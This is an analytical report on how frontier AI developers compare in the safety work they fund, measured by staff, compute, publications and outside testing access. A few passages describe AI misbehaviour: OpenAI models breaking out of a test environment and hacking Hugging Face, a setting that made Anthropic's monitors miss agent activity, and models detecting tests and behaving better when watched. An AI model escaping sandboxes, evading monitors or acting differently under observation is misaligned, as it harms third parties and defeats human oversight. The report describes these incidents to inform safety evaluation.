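The test requires a safety headcount for each developer, but the reports give one only for OpenAI (200) and SpaceXAI (two or three). Subtracting these from the total of 373 leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and DeepMind together. The table below gives them 85 each, but the even split is purely an assumption. The subtraction is also doubtful because Kolter and Olson may have defined safety staff differently.

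The four companies have 11,000 employees in total. Subtracting those at OpenAI and Anthropic leaves about 5,000 for DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The table uses an assumed split of 4,000 and 1,000. The OpenAI and Anthropic headcounts are also somewhat uncertain. The latest reported headcounts were older than the revenue figures, so Epoch AI assumed that staff numbers kept growing at their recent rate.

Revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion for Anthropic and very roughly $13 billion for OpenAI, $19 billion for SpaceX and $400 billion for Alphabet. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

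| Developer | Safety staff | Per 100 employees | Per $1 billion of revenue | Per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 200 | 4.4 | 15 | 115 |
| Google DeepMind | 85 (assumed) | 2.1 | 0.2 (Alphabet) | 54 |
| Anthropic | 85 (assumed) | 5.7 | 19 | 71 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 (SpaceX) | 4 |
| **Spearman's coefficient** | | **0.4** | **−0.8** | **0.8** |

With four actors, only a perfect match is statistically significant, so none of these coefficients is.

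By compute, OpenAI has the highest burden, followed by Anthropic, DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The order by size is the same except that Anthropic and DeepMind are swapped. If Anthropic had fewer than about 73 of the 170 people, DeepMind would rank above it and the coefficient would be 1. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on a split that nobody outside the companies knows.

When size is measured by total staff, Anthropic moves ahead of OpenAI and the coefficient falls to 0.4. The coefficient is very sensitive to the assumed headcounts. If DeepMind had 3,000 employees and SpaceXAI had 2,000, SpaceXAI would be larger than Anthropic and the coefficient would be −0.2.

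Ranked by safety staff relative to revenue, the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and the coefficient is strongly negative, at −0.8. This is mostly because the calculation divides two labs' safety staff by their parent companies' revenue, so the result is not good evidence that small developers carry more of the burden.

SpaceXAI has the lowest burden in all three columns. This is the most believable result in the table, because only a very large error in the staff count would change it. Removing SpaceXAI changes the coefficient by total staff from 0.4 to −0.5 and lowers the coefficient by compute from 0.8 to 0.5. A positive result here would therefore mostly reflect one small developer with almost no safety staff.

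### Promises of compute

Compute is in some ways a better measure of contribution than staff, because it includes the work of AI agents. It also makes burden easy to calculate. If a developer's size is its total compute, its burden is the share of that compute used for safety.

OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The pledged amount did not grow with the company. A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2023 is about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later. The pledge may have been larger if "secured" included chips on order, but OpenAI could still have kept it in full while devoting a small and falling share of its compute to alignment.

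According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI's superalignment team had reportedly struggled to get the computing power it had been promised. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team days later.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This does not fulfil the earlier 20% pledge. Monitoring a model may prevent an accident, but it does not by itself produce knowledge that other developers can use. A 20% overhead is also only 17% of the total (20 units out of 120), and only for the jobs that OpenAI monitors.

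Others have proposed minimum shares for the whole industry. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan describes both proposals. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, would require 25% of compute to go to safety once models score 205 on a capability index on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is a reasonable way to show that such a share isn't absurd, but it is little help in estimating how much safety research AI needs, and ptd calls the proposal "obviously, not enough".

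The Washington think tank IFP instead suggests a conditional rule. If automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff either into making that research safer or into spreading existing AI more widely. A company could follow this rule by serving more customers, without adding to safety research.

### Gan's allocation model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens when a developer shifts compute into safety. The shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i) add up to one:

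x + s + i = 1

They start at 50%, 5% and 45%. The 5% is a scenario assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, marks it as "assumed" in its list of inputs. It should not go into a burden calculation as if it were a measurement of any company.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces later danger. The companion paper sets the speed of learning, relative to the speed at a 5% share, as

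y(s) = ½ + ½√(s / 0.05)

Half of the learning that occurs when 5% of compute goes to safety would happen without any dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 25% gives ½ + ½√5 = 1.62, so five times as much safety compute makes learning only 62% faster. In a scenario where three labs race and catastrophe has a 75% probability, requiring all of them to devote 25% of their compute to safety lowers that probability to 53.6%, while coordinating to slow capability research lowers it to 4.1%. These probabilities depend on the assumptions, but the formula explains why a large safety share helps less than one might expect.

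The speed of learning is assumed to depend on the share of compute that goes to safety rather than the amount, so a developer that doubles its compute while keeping a 5% safety share learns no faster. This simplification is a problem for comparing developers, because 5% of a large developer's compute should support more published research than 5% of a small one's.

The main question in Gan's first paper is where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means spending longer with each dangerous model and waiting longer for better services. The better source depends on how much compute customers can use once capability research is finished. In the baseline, if they would get more than 63.5% of it, finishing early is valuable and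 the extra safety compute should come from customers. Below that share, some of it should come from capability research.

The answer also changes if research already takes more than 64% of a developer's compute. Gan finds that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers, which makes capability research the cheaper source of compute for safety. Two developers with the same safety share may therefore be giving up quite different things, which a burden percentage does not show.

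### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's prospectus, as Gan quotes it, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety is not a separate item in that list.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. This is the most useful figure from any of the developers, although it covers only one week. A large training run would lower the percentage even if the safety work did not change.

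The percentage also excludes the chips that serve customers, so it isn't directly comparable with Gan's 5%, which is a share of all compute. Research accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that still held in July 2026, safety accounted for about 3.6% of the total. Gan's 5% of all compute is equivalent to 9% of research compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for companies to publish their compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks. In its example of a company that has not slowed down, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to research with minimal capability benefits. Another 4%, which the table leaves out, runs classifiers that check for misuse.

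| | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% | 3.6%, if research takes 60% |
| Gan, scenario assumption | 9% | 5% |
| Dean and Larsen, example without a slowdown | 6% | 4% |
| Call by Bengio and others, 2024 | 33% of budgets | 20%, if research takes 60% |

Anthropic's estimate is well below Gan's assumption and less than a fifth of what Bengio and the others asked for, although their figure also covered work on ethical use. An estimate from one company doesn't allow a comparison with other developers. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements. If they checked such figures for several companies, the results would be much better evidence than the staff counts.

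Compute won't be a perfect record of the agents' work either. In the same week of July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, while Claude "leads" 26% of research in a snapshot from August. The dates differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the agents' share of compute can be very different from their share of the work.

### Work that improves both safety and capability

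Some of the most important safety methods also improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers they prefer. One training run can make a chatbot more likely to refuse requests for help making a weapon and better at following ordinary instructions. The same computation produces both effects, so there is no correct way to assign a particular share of it to safety.

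Dean and Larsen count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This suits their purpose of verifying that a company has slowed down, because a company could otherwise keep improving its models under a safety label. But it is too strict for measuring contributions to safety. If a company uses 4% of its compute for pure safety work and 12% for work that improves both safety and capabilities, its burden is 4% under their rule and 16% if all work that improves safety counts.

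A different test, drawn from the joint-product model of NATO, is whether the company would have done the work even if it cared nothing about safety. A company would do much of its human-feedback training anyway as ordinary product development, just as an ally would patrol its own coast without an alliance. Such work can still benefit others, but it isn't much of a sacrifice. However, no record of chip use can establish what a company would have done if it hadn't cared about safety.

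Mixed work also affects whether a minimum share is a good policy. Gan finds that committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. A minimum share would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety work. Dean and Larsen think misclassification can happen without deliberate deception. They suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those a company classifies as having no capability benefit, and having an outside auditor check the totals.

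They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That would be enough to detect a fall in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, the change in their main example. But if the 6% is a share of total compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that their example company uses for research without capability benefits.

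## Published safety research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Publications are one output of a company's safety research, unlike staff and compute, which are inputs. They are a closer measure than headcount of what a company contributes to a public good, because rivals can read them for free, and they are also easier to observe. But companies choose what to publish, and analysts who count the same company's papers can get very different totals.

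### Finke's count

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated what share of three companies' publications was about safety. Finke used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else.

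Finke then rounded each safety probability to one or zero. This loses some information, since ten posts that each had a 45% chance of being safety work would count as none, although the expected number is 4.5. To show how the safety share changed over time, Finke fitted a line with several straight segments to each company's results, with a 90% confidence band.

The results are therefore curves rather than one percentage per company. DeepMind's share was the lowest but seemed to be rising slightly, and OpenAI's was also rising. Anthropic's was falling, a trend Finke calls "very robust". Someone judging the companies only on recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

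The companies' confidence bands overlap or nearly overlap, as expected with so few posts. Anthropic averaged about 17 a year and OpenAI about six. If half of a year's posts were about safety, the 90% range for that year alone would be roughly ±20 percentage points for Anthropic and ±34 for OpenAI. Fitting a line narrows the range by using data from neighbouring years, but the order of the companies remains uncertain. Anthropic's decline can still be statistically clear, because the comparison is only with its own earlier years.

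### Objections and replies

Anthropic runs a separate site for alignment research, which Finke's count left out. One reader used Claude to list 15 items that appeared only there, including a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Most date from 2025, so leaving them out lowers Anthropic's safety share in the period when it seemed to fall. For example, if the main site had 30 posts that year, 12 of them about safety, the share would be 40%, and adding 15 safety posts would raise it to 60%. Finke agreed that a second version should include the site, and published the model's classifications.

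Even without this omission, the decline might not mean that Anthropic did less safety research. Finke suggests that the share of safety work may have stayed the same while the people working on capabilities, for instance on the coding product Claude Code, became more vocal.

DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. If 10 of its 50 papers on language models were about safety, the share would be 20%, but counting another 50 papers on biology would reduce it to 10%. Finke had already warned against comparing a full index of papers with selected blog posts, and thought the index better reflected how researchers spend their time.

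Finke responded to this objection by asking whether removing the unrelated research would be enough. The critic said no, because the important measure is the fraction of work on frontier language models that is about safety, and companies publish little of their work on these models. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the critic answered that companies rarely share research that would improve frontier models. This is the most serious of the objections, because sorting the published papers cannot account for the unpublished ones.

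### How secrecy raises the published share

In this invented example, company A does the same research in both rows but becomes more secretive about capabilities. Company B does twice as much safety research.

| | Safety projects | Capability projects | Safety papers published | Capability papers published | Published safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fairly open | 20 | 80 | 16 | 48 | 25% |
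| A, secretive | 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 32 | 48 | 40% |

A's published share doubles without any extra safety work, and A now looks more committed to safety than B. In general,

published safety ÷ published capability = (safety done ÷ capability done) × (safety publication rate ÷ capability publication rate)

For the secretive version of A, the ratio is 20/80 × 0.8/0.2 = 1, so it publishes equal numbers of each. To infer the mix of research from publications, an analyst would need both publication rates, which outsiders don't know.

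The rates also change. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). If the rules mainly hold back capability papers, they could explain the slight rise in DeepMind's safety share. But safety researchers there also told Finke that getting permission to publish was difficult, which would push the share down.

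Companies have several reasons to hold back safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that some of it would help competitors build more capable systems, and some might have national security implications. Sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. Publishing interpretability research causes relatively few problems, but some work on resisting attacks would show attackers how to get around the defences. A company that specialised in those defences could protect many people outside it and still publish few papers.

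### Other counts by company

The Future of Life Institute counts research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI misuse or misalignment. It includes papers, tools and data, but excludes model cards and work on hallucinations.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
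| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |

Meta has nine publications on the list and SpaceXAI has none. The ranking of companies differs from Finke's, in which DeepMind comes last. A different company led in each of the three full years, so the ranking is not very stable. Anthropic's total nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while its safety share fell in Finke's data. This could happen if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster.

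Counting conference papers puts the three companies in yet another order. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 about AI safety. Of these, 107 have at least one author from DeepMind, 74 have one from OpenAI and 51 have one from Anthropic. This method undercounts companies that publish on their own websites, as Anthropic often does, and it covers years before Anthropic existed.

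DeepMind's total falls from 107 to 42 if joint papers count only when its own researchers led them. The institute's list began as a collection by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. He writes in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* that the collection mostly ignores collaborations with outsiders, which he calls "pretty bad".

Even finding the papers is difficult. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers from the three companies by searching titles for keywords and checking company websites. In an online discussion of the work, a reader reported that the search had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. The search had also included some informal Anthropic updates because the company's website called them papers. Delaney and colleagues preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper, which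 is consistent but favours companies that use the word loosely.

### Weighting by authors, citations and usefulness

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divides credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a company that employs two of four authors gets half the paper and half its citations. A simple count would give a company full credit for a paper that one of its employees wrote with nine academics. The study covers January 2020 to March 2025 and uses a broad definition of safety that includes privacy and bias. By this measure, DeepMind published the most safety papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI had more safety citations.

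Citations show that other researchers used the work, or at least noticed it. But older papers have had more time to collect them, and a rival can adopt a safety technique without citing it. Citation totals also depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit the citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. All of Anthropic's research in the dataset, on any topic, had 8,127 citations. Counting the 2022 paper as safety research would therefore put OpenAI first.

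The rankings of other institutions also depend on which articles are counted. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that, in data up to 2023, Google was among the biggest producers of safety articles, but Carnegie Mellon University ranked first when only highly cited articles were counted.

A test of burden sharing would ideally weight each publication by how much it helps people outside the company make AI safer. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score each paper on his list, but dropped the plan because he expected difficulty finding scorers. On his website AI Lab Watch (2025), he instead rated how much companies boosted safety research elsewhere, giving Anthropic 68%, DeepMind 56% and OpenAI 37%. These ratings cover mentoring and access to models as well as publications, and he describes them as "largely judgment calls". The order matches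 the Future of Life Institute's count, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on his work.

Publications also miss some of the help companies give outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists a DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year for safety research, and a $7.5 million commitment by OpenAI to a similar fund. Papers written with these grants may have no company author.

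### Priority and burden

The share of a company's papers that are about safety measures the priority it gives safety in its published work. The number of safety papers divided by revenue or compute measures its burden. Companies can rank differently on the two measures. Suppose a large company publishes 300 papers, 30 of them about safety, and a company with half as much compute publishes 20, 10 of them about safety. The smaller company gives safety a higher priority (50% against 10%), but the larger one has 1.5 times the burden, measured in safety papers per unit of compute.

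Two of the objections to Finke's study don't apply to burden. Biology papers and secret capability research affect the number of papers a company publishes, but not its size as measured by revenue or chips. Secrecy about safety research still matters, because it lowers the number of published safety papers.

Stein-Perlman thought a smaller lab should get more credit for publishing the same amount, but considered size too hard to measure. Rough estimates of size do exist. The table divides the institute's 2025 counts by Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of that year and by approximate annual revenue. The revenue figures for DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI are those of their parent companies.

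| Developer | Safety publications, 2025 | Per million H100-equivalents | Per $1 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic | 20 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Meta | 1 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Spearman's coefficient** | | **0.6** | **−0.6** |

The sign of the coefficient depends on how size is measured, and neither coefficient is statistically significant. The coefficient for compute is positive only because of Meta and SpaceXAI, which have the least compute and published almost nothing. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the order by burden is the reverse of the order by compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have nine publications each, so their order depends only on the compute estimates.

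Differences in quality could also change these results. OpenAI's burden by compute would equal Anthropic's if OpenAI's publications were on average about 3.2 times as useful as Anthropic's. Citations are a crude test of whether that is plausible, and the available averages cover all generative AI research up to March 2025, not just safety. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper and Anthropic 131, a ratio of 2.1, which is below 3.2. Adding the 13,000 missing citations raises OpenAI's average to about 480 and the ratio to 3.7, which is above it.

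## Time and access given to safety testing

A developer can also contribute to safety by letting outsiders test its models. The simplest measure of this is how many days the testers have before a release, but that leaves out how much work they do and how much they can see. The developer also may not be paying for the work.

### What a developer gives up

Testing costs a developer revenue if it delays a release. Suppose two companies have annual revenues of $50 billion and $5 billion, and each has a new model that would raise its revenue by 10%. A ten-day delay costs them about $137 million and $13.7 million, or 0.27% of annual revenue in both cases. Counting days of delay therefore already adjusts for size, and dividing the count by revenue would adjust for it twice. If the testers work while the developer is still finishing the model, testing may not cost the developer any revenue.

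Tests inside a company place other burdens on it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) study assessments in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The developer has to vet and supervise the evaluators, and its engineers, lawyers and managers have to spend time on the assessment. It also risks leaking trade secrets or having its failures exposed. As long as these assessments are voluntary, rivals can avoid the risks by not taking part. A developer might refuse for that reason alone, so a refusal doesn't prove that it is free-riding.

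Charnock and colleagues expect the work to be a greater burden for the evaluators, because few organisations can do it. When METR sends staff to a developer, METR contributes their time, while the developer contributes access, equipment and help from its own employees. Counting the METR staff's hours as the developer's contribution credits the developer with METR's work, unless the developer pays for those hours.

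Developers get some of the benefit of safety testing themselves, because it finds problems they have their own reasons to want to know about. In a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify the activity of its AI agents, so that its monitors were much less likely to check it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Tests that prevent such an incident save the developer money, but they also protect companies like Hugging Face, which contribute nothing to the tests.

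### Days, hours, compute and access

One METR employee worked on the March pilot for three weeks, or about 15 evaluator-days. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. If they sent at least three people, that visit took at least 18 evaluator-days, more than the pilot. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

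For tests before a release, the version of the model that testers get also matters. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model may change before release. The final version is the right one to test, but it leaves less time to act on the results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that used both, comparing the model with pre-release checkpoints.

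A count of testing days would miss most of the access given in some assessments, and some have no release date to count back from. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, during a one-month window. In other cases the access is mainly to documents. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

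Counting days up to publication overstates testing time if the count includes time for fixing problems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which may be sensible.

Compute is a better measure for automated tests, which can run thousands of trials with little human work. But METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal compute use, so some may not know how much their tests consume.

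### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes the terms in more detail.

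OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
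|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Evaluators | Six | Six | Not stated |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories, but no veto | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

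The other two agreements are harder to put in a table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and to decide independently what to investigate within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work. If so, more of its benefit is private than in the other three agreements.

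OpenAI's programme includes the most organisations. OpenAI may also lead in evaluator hours, since Apollo's team alone matches the size of METR's team at Anthropic for four months. But Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so it is unclear which company leads in hours. Anthropic gives the deepest access, and its arrangement with METR has no fixed end.

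Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like" and will report which requests for more access OpenAI declined. It is not accepting payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of compute.

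Deep access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic heavily redacted the October assessment, and told METR that it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but other researchers still can't check or build on the evidence.

METR could nevertheless publish a disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had difficulty reaching this conclusion themselves.

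### The Summer 2026 index

An expert score that combines time, access and quality can hide differences between companies. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+. Meta got a D+, SpaceXAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute says OpenAI leads this category because it tests for a broader range of risks and works with a variety of outside testers, but OpenAI got the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

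Three of the grade's six indicators concern internal testing: tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for bringing out those capabilities, and trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. The other three are independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. Reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, so a company can earn a C+ with little outside testing if its internal tests are good.

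The written findings are more informative than the grades. No company had run human trials on the flagship models in the index, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which the institute regards as limiting their independence. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Counting the days before public release would therefore make that testing seem to come earlier in the model's use than it did.

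One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". But the evidence for the index ended on 3 June, four months before the company announced METR's employee-like access.

The grades are a reasonable guide to which companies had more thorough testing on the public record in mid-2026, but a poor guide to cost. The reviewers could not always tell whether a company had done little testing or had disclosed little of it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

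The grades don't measure burden either. Among the five frontier developers, the Spearman coefficient between compute and risk-assessment grade is 0.89, the highest possible when three of the five have the same grade. This indicates that developers with more compute got better grades, but it doesn't show that they gave up a larger share of their resources. Dividing the grades by compute doesn't help, because Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, and Anthropic would be assigned a higher burden only because it has fewer chips.

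### What to divide testing by

Evaluator-days and test compute are absolute amounts, so they need to be divided by a measure of company size. Revenue is a natural divisor when the developer pays for the evaluators. For test compute, the natural divisor is the developer's total compute, which gives the share of its chips used for testing. An analyst can use capability scores to find companies with similarly capable models and compare them, but the scores don't work as divisors.

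Dividing by the number of releases instead measures how much testing the average release gets. In an invented example, one company makes ten releases a year and has outsiders test each one briefly, while a second makes one release a year and has outsiders test it at length. The first has revenue of $40 billion and 0.8 million H100-equivalents, and the second has $15 billion and 1.2 million. Both companies pay their evaluators.

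| | Ten short tests | One long test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator-days per test | 10 | 60 |
| Total evaluator-days | 100 | 60 |
| Per release | 10 | 60 |
| Per $1 billion of revenue | 2.5 | 4 |
| Per million H100-equivalents | 125 | 50 |

The company with ten short tests contributes more in total and relative to compute. The other contributes more per release and relative to revenue.

The number of evaluator-days per release also depends on what counts as a release. If the first company's ten releases are all minor variants of one model, an analyst could reasonably count them as one, which would give that company 100 evaluator-days per release against the second company's 60. Counting only releases that add substantial capabilities or remove a safeguard would be better, but someone has to decide which releases qualify.

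A more serious problem is that a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If a company kept its most dangerous model in-house, that model would not count as a release, and the company's testing per release could look excellent. For risks from internal use, it is better to divide by the number of models in internal use, or the number of months they are in use, than by the number of releases.

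### Capable models and automated tests

The same amount of testing time gives less scrutiny to a more capable model, because it can do more kinds of harm and carry out longer tasks. Such a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Charnock and colleagues cite research on one stage of o3's training, during which explicit signs that the model suspected a test rose from 2% to over 20%. To account for this, evaluators have to build more realistic tests or look for evidence in the model's internals and in records of its ordinary use.

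Dividing the evaluator-days a company provides by the number a thorough test of its model needs would be a fairer way to compare companies than counting days alone. Suppose one company's model needs 20 evaluator-days and another's needs 60. If both companies allow 20, the first model gets a full test and the second gets a third of one. However, estimates of how much testing a new model needs are rough at best.

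Automation can greatly reduce the human time a test takes. Reading 1,000 records of an agent's work at six minutes each takes 100 hours. If an AI system reads them all and flags 50, evaluators can read those and a random 100 of the rest in 15 hours. This shorter test is just as good if the AI system misses nothing important.

But that condition is doubtful. During the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The random sample offers only limited protection. If ten of the 950 unflagged records contained a serious problem, there would be about a one in three chance that the 100 records people read included none of them.

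## Government AI safety institutes and the size of their countries

Governments also pay for safety testing and research, so countries can be compared much as they are in NATO, with GDP as the usual measure of size. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or researches their risks, whatever its official name. The UK set up the first in November 2023. By the time Australia founded one two years later, members of an international network had nine, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. These institutes cost very little compared with armies. The UK's, the most generously funded of the four compared here, takes about 0.002% of GDP.

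### What the budgets cover

The test below uses the UK, the US, Canada and Japan, whose governments give a figure for the institute itself. It leaves out the EU, South Korea, Singapore, France and Australia, so it covers fewer than half of the nine.

The UK figures come from the science department, DSIT (2025), and the US figures from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST is the standards agency that houses the US centre. The Canadian figures come from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and the Japanese figures from the Cabinet Office of Japan's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the country's institute.

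| Institute | Budget | Period | Status | Research grants or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK; DSIT | £60 million | Each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | No breakdown |
| US; Gates and Szakal | $11.0 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Current budget | No breakdown |
| Canada; Government of Canada | C$50 million | Five years | Pledged | Includes research grants |
| Japan; Cabinet Office | ¥8.8 billion | One supplementary budget | Allocated | Includes a test bed, computing and commissioned research |

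None of these figures is a record of money spent. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and won't necessarily match the final accounts. The American figure could also be slightly lower, since Congress allowed "up to" $10 million for the centre, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) still put the allocation at $10 million in November.

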